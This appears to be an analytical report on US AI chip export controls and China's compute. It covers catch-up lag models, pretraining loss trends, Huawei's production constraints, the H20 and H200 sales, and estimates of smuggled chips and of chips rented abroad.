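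Suppose the lab with 20,000 H100s would need two years to train a model with today's methods. If efficiency triples each year, the same model would take 244 days with next year's methods and 81 days with those of the year after, without any new chips. Critics can fairly say that a limit on hardware therefore loses two thirds of its effect each year against any fixed level of capability.

Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect: reaching a given performance takes less and less investment, so more developers can manage it. Their reply to the objection is that the same improvements also have a performance effect, because a given investment buys a better and better model. They write the relationship as

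p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money spent on training compute, f_h turns money into operations and depends on the hardware, and f_a turns operations into performance p and depends on the algorithms. When either function improves, the small developer can reach the leader's old position, but the leader has moved on. In the example, the developer with 100,000 chips has the new methods too. After two years, its 146-day run produces a model that would once have taken 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, and its rival still has a fifth of its compute.

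Which effect matters more depends on what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China from gaining a particular ability, such as help with designing a weapon, the access effect is decisive and the controls can only delay this. If the aim is to keep American models ahead, the ratio of American to Chinese compute matters, and efficiency doesn't by itself reduce it. BIS justified the first chip rules mainly by citing weapons and surveillance, and the argument that efficiency weakens the controls is strongest for those uses.

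The reply also depends on some conditions, one of which is that models still have room to improve. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute has helped little with that task since. Some commercial uses of language models may reach a similar ceiling, after which a cheaper Chinese model would do just as well. Cyberattacks and scientific research seem much further from such a ceiling.

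Another condition is that everyone gets the new methods. Pilz and colleagues expect leading companies to keep some of theirs secret, which would widen the gap. But when a leading company publishes its model's parameters, others can use the model without training their own.

Their basic model also assumes that everyone can get cheaper hardware, which export controls are designed to prevent. The computing power that a dollar buys in GPUs has doubled about every two years. A company stuck with one generation of chips would fall behind its rivals by a factor of about 1.4 a year for this reason alone, even if it matched their spending and knowledge. Hardware controls can therefore keep working while algorithms improve, although rented chips, smuggling and better Chinese chips can all reduce the gap.

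Finally, some methods work better at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model, so the new methods appear to be about 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company uses the new methods in a run of only 10^25 FLOP, the old methods could match the result with 2.5 × 10^25, so the new ones are only 2.5 times as efficient at that scale. The paper asks whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed stock of chips, but a lab under export controls is in a similar position and may gain less than the leaders do from the same methods, even if it adopts all of them.

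### Three ways to make up for a tenfold shortage

Pilz and colleagues' argument implies that better methods help a small lab catch up only if they help it more than they help its larger rivals. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026) applies this test to labs with about a tenth of the frontier's compute. That fraction is based on actual spending in 2025, when Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Such a lab can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models.

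DeepSeek's well-known inventions include multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of a long text, and GRPO, a simpler form of RL that compares each attempt at a task with other attempts at it. A shortage of chips gives researchers a reason to look for savings, and a small lab can take risks because it loses less when a run fails.

Larger labs can test more ideas, and some of the best ideas help mainly at large scale. These labs can also pay researchers more. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn roughly twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Google and OpenAI developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This history makes it hard to believe that scarce compute alone produces better research, though it doesn't prove that abundant compute led to these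 advances, since both companies also had exceptional people and an early start.

Copying a leading model is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the o1 figure is a guess.

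A lab that copies the leader still needs time to work out what the leader did, and then perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so copying has evidently not removed their need for research compute. American labs can also copy Chinese ones, which is easier when the Chinese labs publish their methods and parameters, as DeepSeek did.

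The third way is distillation, which mainly helps labs that are behind. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. These labs would still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task, and the leading labs can choose not to release their strongest models.

Epoch AI concludes that these methods probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage, and it doesn't expect the gap between American and Chinese AI to narrow much for two or three years. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence on distillation is thin. The conclusion is also only about whether labs with that shortage can catch up, not how far behind they would be.

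### An illustrative model of the lag

A simple calculation shows how a shortage of compute turns into a delay. It illustrates the logic and is not a forecast.

Suppose the leading lab trains a model today, and a follower has a tenth of the compute it would need to match that model with today's methods. The follower's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result threefold a year. Its effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the quality of the methods, therefore grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5-fold a year. The follower catches up with today's model when this growth has made up the factor of ten:

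lag in years = ln 10 ÷ ln 7.5 ≈ 1.14

That is a lag of about 14 months. If copying and distillation let the follower reach the same capability with a third of the compute it would otherwise need, it has to make up only a factor of 10/3, and the lag falls to about 7 months.

In the table, threefold yearly growth assumes a follower that gets no additional compute and relies entirely on better algorithms. Growth of 13.5-fold assumes the same algorithmic progress and a 4.5-fold yearly increase in compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that frontier training runs grow 4- to 5-fold a year, and 4.5 is the middle of that range.

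| Compute shortage | Catch-up advantage | Lag at 3-fold growth | Lag at 7.5-fold growth | Lag at 13.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | None | 18 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 6 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10-fold | None | 25 months | 14 months | 11 months |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 13 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| 20-fold | None | 33 months | 18 months | 14 months |
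| 20-fold | 3-fold | 21 months | 11 months | 9 months |

At 7.5-fold annual growth, halving a follower's compute adds about 4 months to its lag, whether it starts with half the leader's compute or a twentieth. This helps separate the effect of the controls from the effect of having less money. If a Chinese startup would have had a fifth of the leader's compute in a free market and the controls leave it with a tenth, the controls account for about 4 months of its 14-month lag.

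The controls have a larger effect if they slow the growth of the follower's compute as well as reducing the amount. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, roughly quadrupling each year. If a follower's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would need 14 months to match a model the leader trains today but about 19 months to match one the leader trains in two years.

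The catch-up advantage is the least certain number. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* discusses an estimate that the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls 60-fold a year, compared with the threefold above. At that rate, and with compute growing 2.5-fold a year, a lab with a tenfold shortage would catch up in five to six months. But a critic in the discussion pointed out that the method's individual results ranged from 1.15 to more than 10^16, which is a good reason not to trust the average. The critic also suspected that catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google is much harder than catching up with developers who trained their models inefficiently.

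The model treats all compute as interchangeable and leaves out data, talent and the time it takes to set up a training run. It also measures the lag in months, which becomes misleading when progress speeds up. If everyone's methods improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 9 months behind instead of 14, even though the compute gap hadn't changed.

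### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Progress sped up in 2026, at least by one important measure, pretraining loss. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these values over many tokens, and lower is better.

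*Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the losses of OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code that they had not trained on. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 37 percent for the correct next token. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, or about 40 percent. A model with a loss of about 0.76, or about 47 percent, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

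*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Under scaling laws, compute has diminishing returns, so steady growth in compute should have made the loss fall gradually more slowly.

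The improvement has several possible explanations. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and finally used chips it already had. AI-assisted research may also have contributed, as it seems to have at Anthropic. Part of the improvement may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, although he doubts that measurement error explains the pattern. Raschka would like the same losses plotted against training FLOP. Without that chart, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

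How easily Chinese labs can match OpenAI's improvement depends heavily on what caused it. If OpenAI improved mainly by using more chips, they can't follow without more chips. If it found better methods, those will probably spread, but OpenAI has not published them, so the labs will have to rediscover them through experiments. If AI systems did much of the research, the advantage goes to companies with strong internal models and enough hardware to run many copies.

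A lag measured in months can mislead. If a follower's model has a loss 0.05 higher than OpenAI's, the follower is more than two years behind at OpenAI's old pace of improvement, but only about four months behind at the new pace. If the follower kept improving at the old pace while OpenAI improved at the new one, the gap in loss would grow by 0.134 in a year, about as much as OpenAI would have improved in six years at its pace before 2026.

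However, loss doesn't capture everything a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that it leaves out the effects of RL altogether. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, and that much of the difference came from RL. A lab that falls behind in pretraining can therefore close some of the gap with RL.

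Chinese labs may have stayed so close for so long partly because OpenAI's pretraining barely improved, leaving them little to catch up with there. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's progress came mostly from reasoning and other post-training, which rivals had begun to reproduce within months. Pretraining started improving again in early 2026. Kimi K3 came out only about five months later, too soon to show whether a lab with far fewer chips can keep up with the new pace.

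## Counting chips in China: legal imports and Chinese-made chips

No public register shows how many AI chips Chinese companies can use. Foreign companies sold them some chips legally, Chinese factories made others, smugglers brought in still others, and data centers abroad rent them a large number. Legal sales and Chinese production are the best documented, so estimates of them are the most reliable part of any total.

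### How analysts count chips

To count legal imports, analysts usually start with the seller's accounts. Epoch AI combines earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Dividing the revenue from a chip by its price gives the number sold, which can then be converted to H100e. For example, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the H100's launch price of $34,000, that is about 70,000 chips, or about 70,000 H100e if they were all H200s, because the two chips calculate equally fast. The price is the least certain part of the estimate, since buyers rarely disclose what they paid.

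Customs records show which country the hardware went to, regardless of who owns it. They mostly list servers rather than the chips inside, so analysts have to estimate how many chips each shipment contained.

Estimates of Chinese chip production often start with manufacturing. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many silicon wafers go into Huawei's Ascend chips, how many working pieces each wafer yields, and how much memory is available to finish them. Whichever runs out first, the working pieces or the memory, limits how many chips Huawei can make.

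Satellite images provide a check on individual sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to study a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia. It estimates the site's power from the rooftop cooling equipment and uses the blur of spinning fans to judge which buildings were running. It puts the site's capacity at 81,000 H100e in August 2026, about 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

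### What an H100-equivalent hides

Estimates of China's computing power depend heavily on the unit, as Nvidia's H20 shows. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped the sales in April 2025, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part study published by the newsletter ChinaTalk in April 2026. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, so these chips count as only 224,000 H100e, which is the better guide for pretraining. But its memory bandwidth is slightly higher than the H100's, so by that measure they equal about 1.8 million H100s, which is the better guide for serving users.

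Software can matter as much as memory. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which a rack of Nvidia chips produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, the software for Chinese chips is bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, so Chinese developers still prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. An H100e of Huawei chips therefore probably does less work than an H100e of Nvidia chips.

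A count of sales also includes chips that have since broken. ChinaTalk didn't subtract any that had burned out, and it noted that Nvidia won't service smuggled chips.

### ChinaTalk's count

Aqib Zakaria, who wrote the first part of the study, added up chips by source. The main entries for legal imports and Chinese-made chips are as follows.

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
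| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD (two models) | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Nine other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |

Legal imports come to about 460,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000. More than 80 percent of that is A800s, H800s and H20s, which Nvidia designed for China. The AMD entry looks too high, because it counts one model as about two thirds of an H100, and a chip that fast would have needed a license, but any error is too small to affect the total.

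Chinese-made chips total about 904,000 H100e (range: 560,000 to 1.1 million). Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of that total. The other makers, led by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, together shipped nearly as many chips as Huawei, but theirs were much less powerful.

Zakaria then added rough estimates of about 450,000 H100e for smuggled chips and about a million for chips rented abroad. The total is 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of the uncertainty comes from the smuggled and rented chips.

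### The demand-side estimate

In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino worked from the opposite direction, estimating how many chips China would need for everything it does with AI. The two writers didn't compare numbers until both had finished.

Corvino estimated that serving models in China would take 237,000 H100e running continuously. The estimate covers chatbots, business software, recommendations, video generation, surveillance and other uses. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, especially at night, so Corvino assumed 55 percent utilization, which raised the estimate to 431,000 H100e.

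For training, Corvino took the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for one model, added 50 percent in case of underreporting, and scaled up to cover other labs, failed runs and experiments. This gave 298 million H100e-hours a year. A training cluster that runs for four months a year at 80 percent utilization supplies about 2,336 hours per chip, so training would need about 128,000 H100e. Serving and training together would need about 558,000.

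That is only a fifth of Zakaria's total. Corvino closed the gap by assuming that just 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, while the rest are in transit, awaiting installation, idle between runs or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million

Dividing the 558,000 chips by 10 percent instead of 20 would give 5.6 million, and dividing by 30 percent would give 1.9 million. Corvino acknowledges this sensitivity. The division also seems to count some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes serving chips that are idle at night and training chips that are idle for most of the year. On average, about 237,000 serving chips and 34,000 training chips are working at any given time, and dividing their sum by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million.

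The close match between the two totals is therefore mostly luck. The supply-side count is the better estimate. The demand-side figure adds little beyond showing that China's visible AI activity doesn't require more chips than Zakaria found.

### Why China's share is 5, 10 or 14 percent

Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, compared with about 25 percent for Google alone, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Zakaria's total, by contrast, is about 14 percent of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

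The estimates differ almost entirely because they count different chips. Epoch AI includes Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that mainland customers own, and leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from the smaller Chinese makers. When ChinaTalk's figures are added one group at a time, the share starts close to Epoch AI's and ends at Zakaria's.

| Chips included | Running total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
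|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 5.8% |
| Plus other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 6.8% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9.1% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.85 million | 14.2% |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives another estimate, based on customs records and domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Customs records track where chips are rather than who owns them, and they can include servers that reached China without a US license, so the 10 percent doesn't mean that China doubled its share in ten months. It is close to the 9 percent that ChinaTalk's figures give for chips physically in China.

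An official Chinese figure is in the same range. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, pointed out by a ChinaTalk reader, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). That equals about 1.6 million H100e if these are 16-bit operations, or half as much if they are 8-bit.

China's share has probably fallen since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, more than the world's total stock in the table above, and Huawei to produce 880,000.

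### What limits Huawei

Huawei mostly relies on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, to make its Ascend chips. SMIC can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, so it uses an older type and prints each fine layer in several passes. This is slower and causes more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

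Defects also limit the size of each die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. If defects are spread evenly, the yield, or share of dies that work, falls exponentially with area. In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimeters has a yield of 70 percent. An AI die of 800 square millimeters is 5.8 times as large, so its yield would be 0.7 to the power of 5.8, or about 12 percent. This is probably why Huawei built its 2026 chip from two dies of about 400 square millimeters, after using two of about 665 square millimeters for the 910C.

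For two years Huawei avoided much of this problem by getting dies from TSMC through a front company, in violation of the controls. Patel and colleagues estimated that it got more than 2.9 million. They expected SMIC to have enough capacity to replace these dies by the end of 2025 if it gave Ascend chips a larger share of its production. China had also bought years' worth of chipmaking equipment in advance, which was easier because Japan and the Netherlands often matched US restrictions months later or not at all.

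High-bandwidth memory is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of the US memory controls in December 2024 and their enforcement. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips. In trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to loosen the controls on memory but not on lithography machines, which suggests that Chinese officials also saw memory as the bottleneck.

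Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign memory. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million, partly because Huawei designed a chip that needs no HBM:

| Chip and memory | Estimated 2026 output |
|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, slower non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C, stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
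| Ascend 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The 950PR and 950DT use the same dies and count equally in H100e, but the 950PR has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second and the 950DT has 4. Huawei intends the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and the 950DT for generating the answers, which takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Half of Huawei's output is therefore of limited use for generating text, whether for customers or for reinforcement learning. Only 16 percent of its output depends on HBM that China can make.

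Reports from autumn 2026 suggest that the shortage was getting worse. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, planned to start making HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, by the end of the year, but that only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked, compared with about 70 percent at South Korea's SK Hynix. Huawei told some customers to find their own HBM, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that in late November no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM without naming the supplier.

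Prices also rose, with Huawei quoting more than $37,000 for a 950DT in September, up 20 to 50 percent in two months, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed the chip would cost $20,000. At that price, Nvidia's B300, which costs about $40,000, offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much, though Chinese companies can't legally buy it.

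### Huawei's roadmap and Nvidia's

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips in each of the next two generations. Since SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 percent, most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package.

| Year | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950, about half an H100 at 8 bits | B300, nearly 7 times the 950 at 4 bits; first Rubin chips |
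| 2027 | Ascend 960, twice the 950 | Rubin |
| 2028 | Ascend 970, four times the 950 and close to Nvidia's B200 of 2024 | Rubin Ultra; Feynman, probably with stacked logic dies |
| 2029 | Ascend 980 | Feynman |
| 2030 | Ascend 990, Huawei's first AI chip with stacked logic dies | Possibly Feynman's successor |

On this schedule Huawei stays three to four years behind, even if it meets every target. Its best hope of catching up is to stack dies, which increases density without better lithography. The export controls don't cover most of the machines for this. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of them, earned 27 percent of its revenue in China in early 2025 and 45 percent by the end of that year. But stacking also worsens the yield problem, because a single bad die ruins the stack. Huawei is therefore starting with small phone chips.

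Huawei is more competitive in large systems. It already links 384 chips in one high-speed network and planned to ship a system of 8,192 in late 2026. The 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack can all exchange data at full speed at once, but in Huawei's largest system, distant chips share links that can become congested. That system's performance therefore depends heavily on the software and the task.

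Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, once the stockpile is gone, and splits Nvidia's advantage into two factors:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

Multiplying the memory gap by the chip gap puts Nvidia's output at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100 times in 2028 (11 × 9). Huawei would make about a million H100e in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output, or 3.2 percent measured by memory bandwidth. The memory gap shrinks quickly as CXMT expands, while the chip gap widens. Controls on memory account for most of the overall gap now, and by 2028 controls on chipmaking tools will matter about as much.

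### The H20 and H200 sales

The United States has twice blocked and then reopened legal chip sales to China. Its April 2025 license requirement stopped H20 shipments. Washington agreed that summer to allow them again, but ChinaTalk counts no H20s sold after April. According to Epoch AI, Huawei overtook Nvidia during the interruption as China's largest source of AI compute, at least on paper.

The H200 has more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed. President Trump announced in 2025 that he would allow sales of it to approved Chinese customers, and BIS eased its licensing policy in January 2026. The US government approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. It also collected a 25 percent tariff, because the chips had to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

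Few chips reached China at first. In July, Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By then the obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. The first deliveries under Chinese import licenses came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each reportedly had US permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

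In early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval, according to two unnamed sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That would be more computing power than all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $34,000 each, 600,000 chips would have brought in about $20 billion, but Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from such sales in the quarter to late October. Kessler's statement makes large sales before that unlikely. Perhaps Nvidia or its partners still own most of the chips, or the sources overstated the number.

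On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping the licensed chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reports. Legal imports have therefore nearly stopped again, although US policy now allows them. Part of China's chip shortage in late 2026 is Beijing's own choice, so the controls don't account for all of it.

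### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Jensen Huang and other critics argue that the controls give Huawei a protected market. They say companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's, the revenue pays for better chips, and the customers' engineers find and fix faults in Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks such a cycle is possible but sees only the beginnings of one.

Huawei's growth fits the argument. Its output rose from about 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 to 805,000 in 2025 and an estimated 1.5 million in 2026. Its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022, the year of the first chip rule, to $7.3 billion in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei developed the 950PR largely because it couldn't get enough HBM.

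But Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of parts. It has raised prices by a fifth or more in two months and asked buyers to bring their own memory, so an extra customer does little to increase production. The effect of the controls on self-sufficiency depends on what they restrict, because limits on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while limits on tools and memory reduce how many it can make. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They favor tighter controls, and they underestimated how well Huawei would work around the shortage, but even a much lower figure would exceed what it actually made.

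The H200 episode is evidence against the hope that selling chips would slow China's drive for independence. Beijing turned away hundreds of thousands of H200s that its own companies wanted. Critics can reply that Beijing learned from four years of changing US rules not to rely on American suppliers. They may well be right, but if so, renewed sales wouldn't undo the damage.

Sales would have a more certain effect on how much compute China has now. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that 3 million H200s in one year would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. It also claims that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That seems too strong, because a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would be 88 million H100e, not far below what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

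The critics' case is stronger over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is less than Nvidia's output in 2026, but at least four times the total compute, from all sources, that ChinaTalk found China could use. The United States would also have no control over who bought Huawei's chips.

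## Counting the leaks: smuggled chips and chips rented abroad

Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad make up about half of the computing power that ChinaTalk found China could use. They are much harder to count than the rest because smugglers hide their shipments and cloud companies don't publish customer lists. Moving a restricted chip into China without a license violates US export rules, but until November 2026 a Chinese company could lawfully rent the same chip in Malaysia.

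### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Smuggled chips leave the legitimate supply chain outside China and end up with buyers inside the country. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates their number separately at each end. The diversion estimate uses indictments and news investigations, which show how many chips went missing from the supply chain. The resale estimate uses reporters' interviews with Chinese dealers, which give an idea of how many went on sale. Both estimates cover only chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025.

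For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

Two cases account for almost 90 percent of the total. The true amount could be lower than 282,000 H100e, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It could also be much higher, since the list includes only cases that journalists and prosecutors have found.

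Epoch AI adjusts for both problems. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It then takes off about 20 percent for inaccurate reporting and divides by the detection rate, the share of all smuggling that has come to light. With the middle value of each assumption, the calculation goes roughly like this:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

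153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 612,000

Epoch AI's own estimate comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws a random value for each assumption. The median is about 530,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The detection rate affects the result more than any other input. The table shows the results of the same division at other rates, using the middle assumptions, then assuming that none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, and then that every alleged chip did.

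| Detection rate | Middle assumptions | No Megaspeed chips | Every alleged chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 | 1,090,000 | 2,820,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 | 434,000 | 1,130,000 |
| 50% | 306,000 | 217,000 | 564,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 | 136,000 | 353,000 |

Clearing Megaspeed completely would lower the estimate by less than a third. Raising the assumed detection rate from 10 to 80 percent would divide it by eight, and nobody has measured that rate for chips. Epoch AI chose a median near 25 percent partly because about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud is detected. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier deals. The comparisons seem reasonable, but they are still analogies. Epoch AI's main text gives the range as 10 to 80 percent, but a note gives it as 10 to 60 percent.

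A single rate also treats large and small schemes alike. If billion-dollar schemes are more likely to attract investigators than a dealer who moves fifty chips, dividing by 0.25 adds too much to the Supermicro and Megaspeed figures and too little to the small cases.

### The dealers' side

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. One dealer told the Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

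Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells, a method from an earlier study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Because these ranges are so lopsided, the best midpoint is the geometric mean (the square root of the low end times the high end), which gives about 75 dealers selling 1,570 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the total to 144,000. Its full model produces a higher number because it includes a few very large dealers.

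For both years together, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages the simulated results of the diversion and resale estimates, giving diversion more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of all the compute physically in China.

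The combined median is closer to the resale figure even though the diversion estimate gets more weight. This is a side effect of averaging two distributions with long tails of very high values. The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is also higher than the bottom of either estimate alone. Averaging narrows a range when the errors are independent, but these two estimates rely partly on the same news investigations. A figure nearer 500,000, with a wider range, would fit the evidence about as well.

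### How the estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist covered 2024, and ChinaTalk's Aqib Zakaria extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI sets their results beside its own:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips, 103,000 H100e (CNAS) | 169,000 chips, 159,000 H100e |
| 2025 | 216,000 chips, 312,000 H100e (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 chips, 480,000 H100e |

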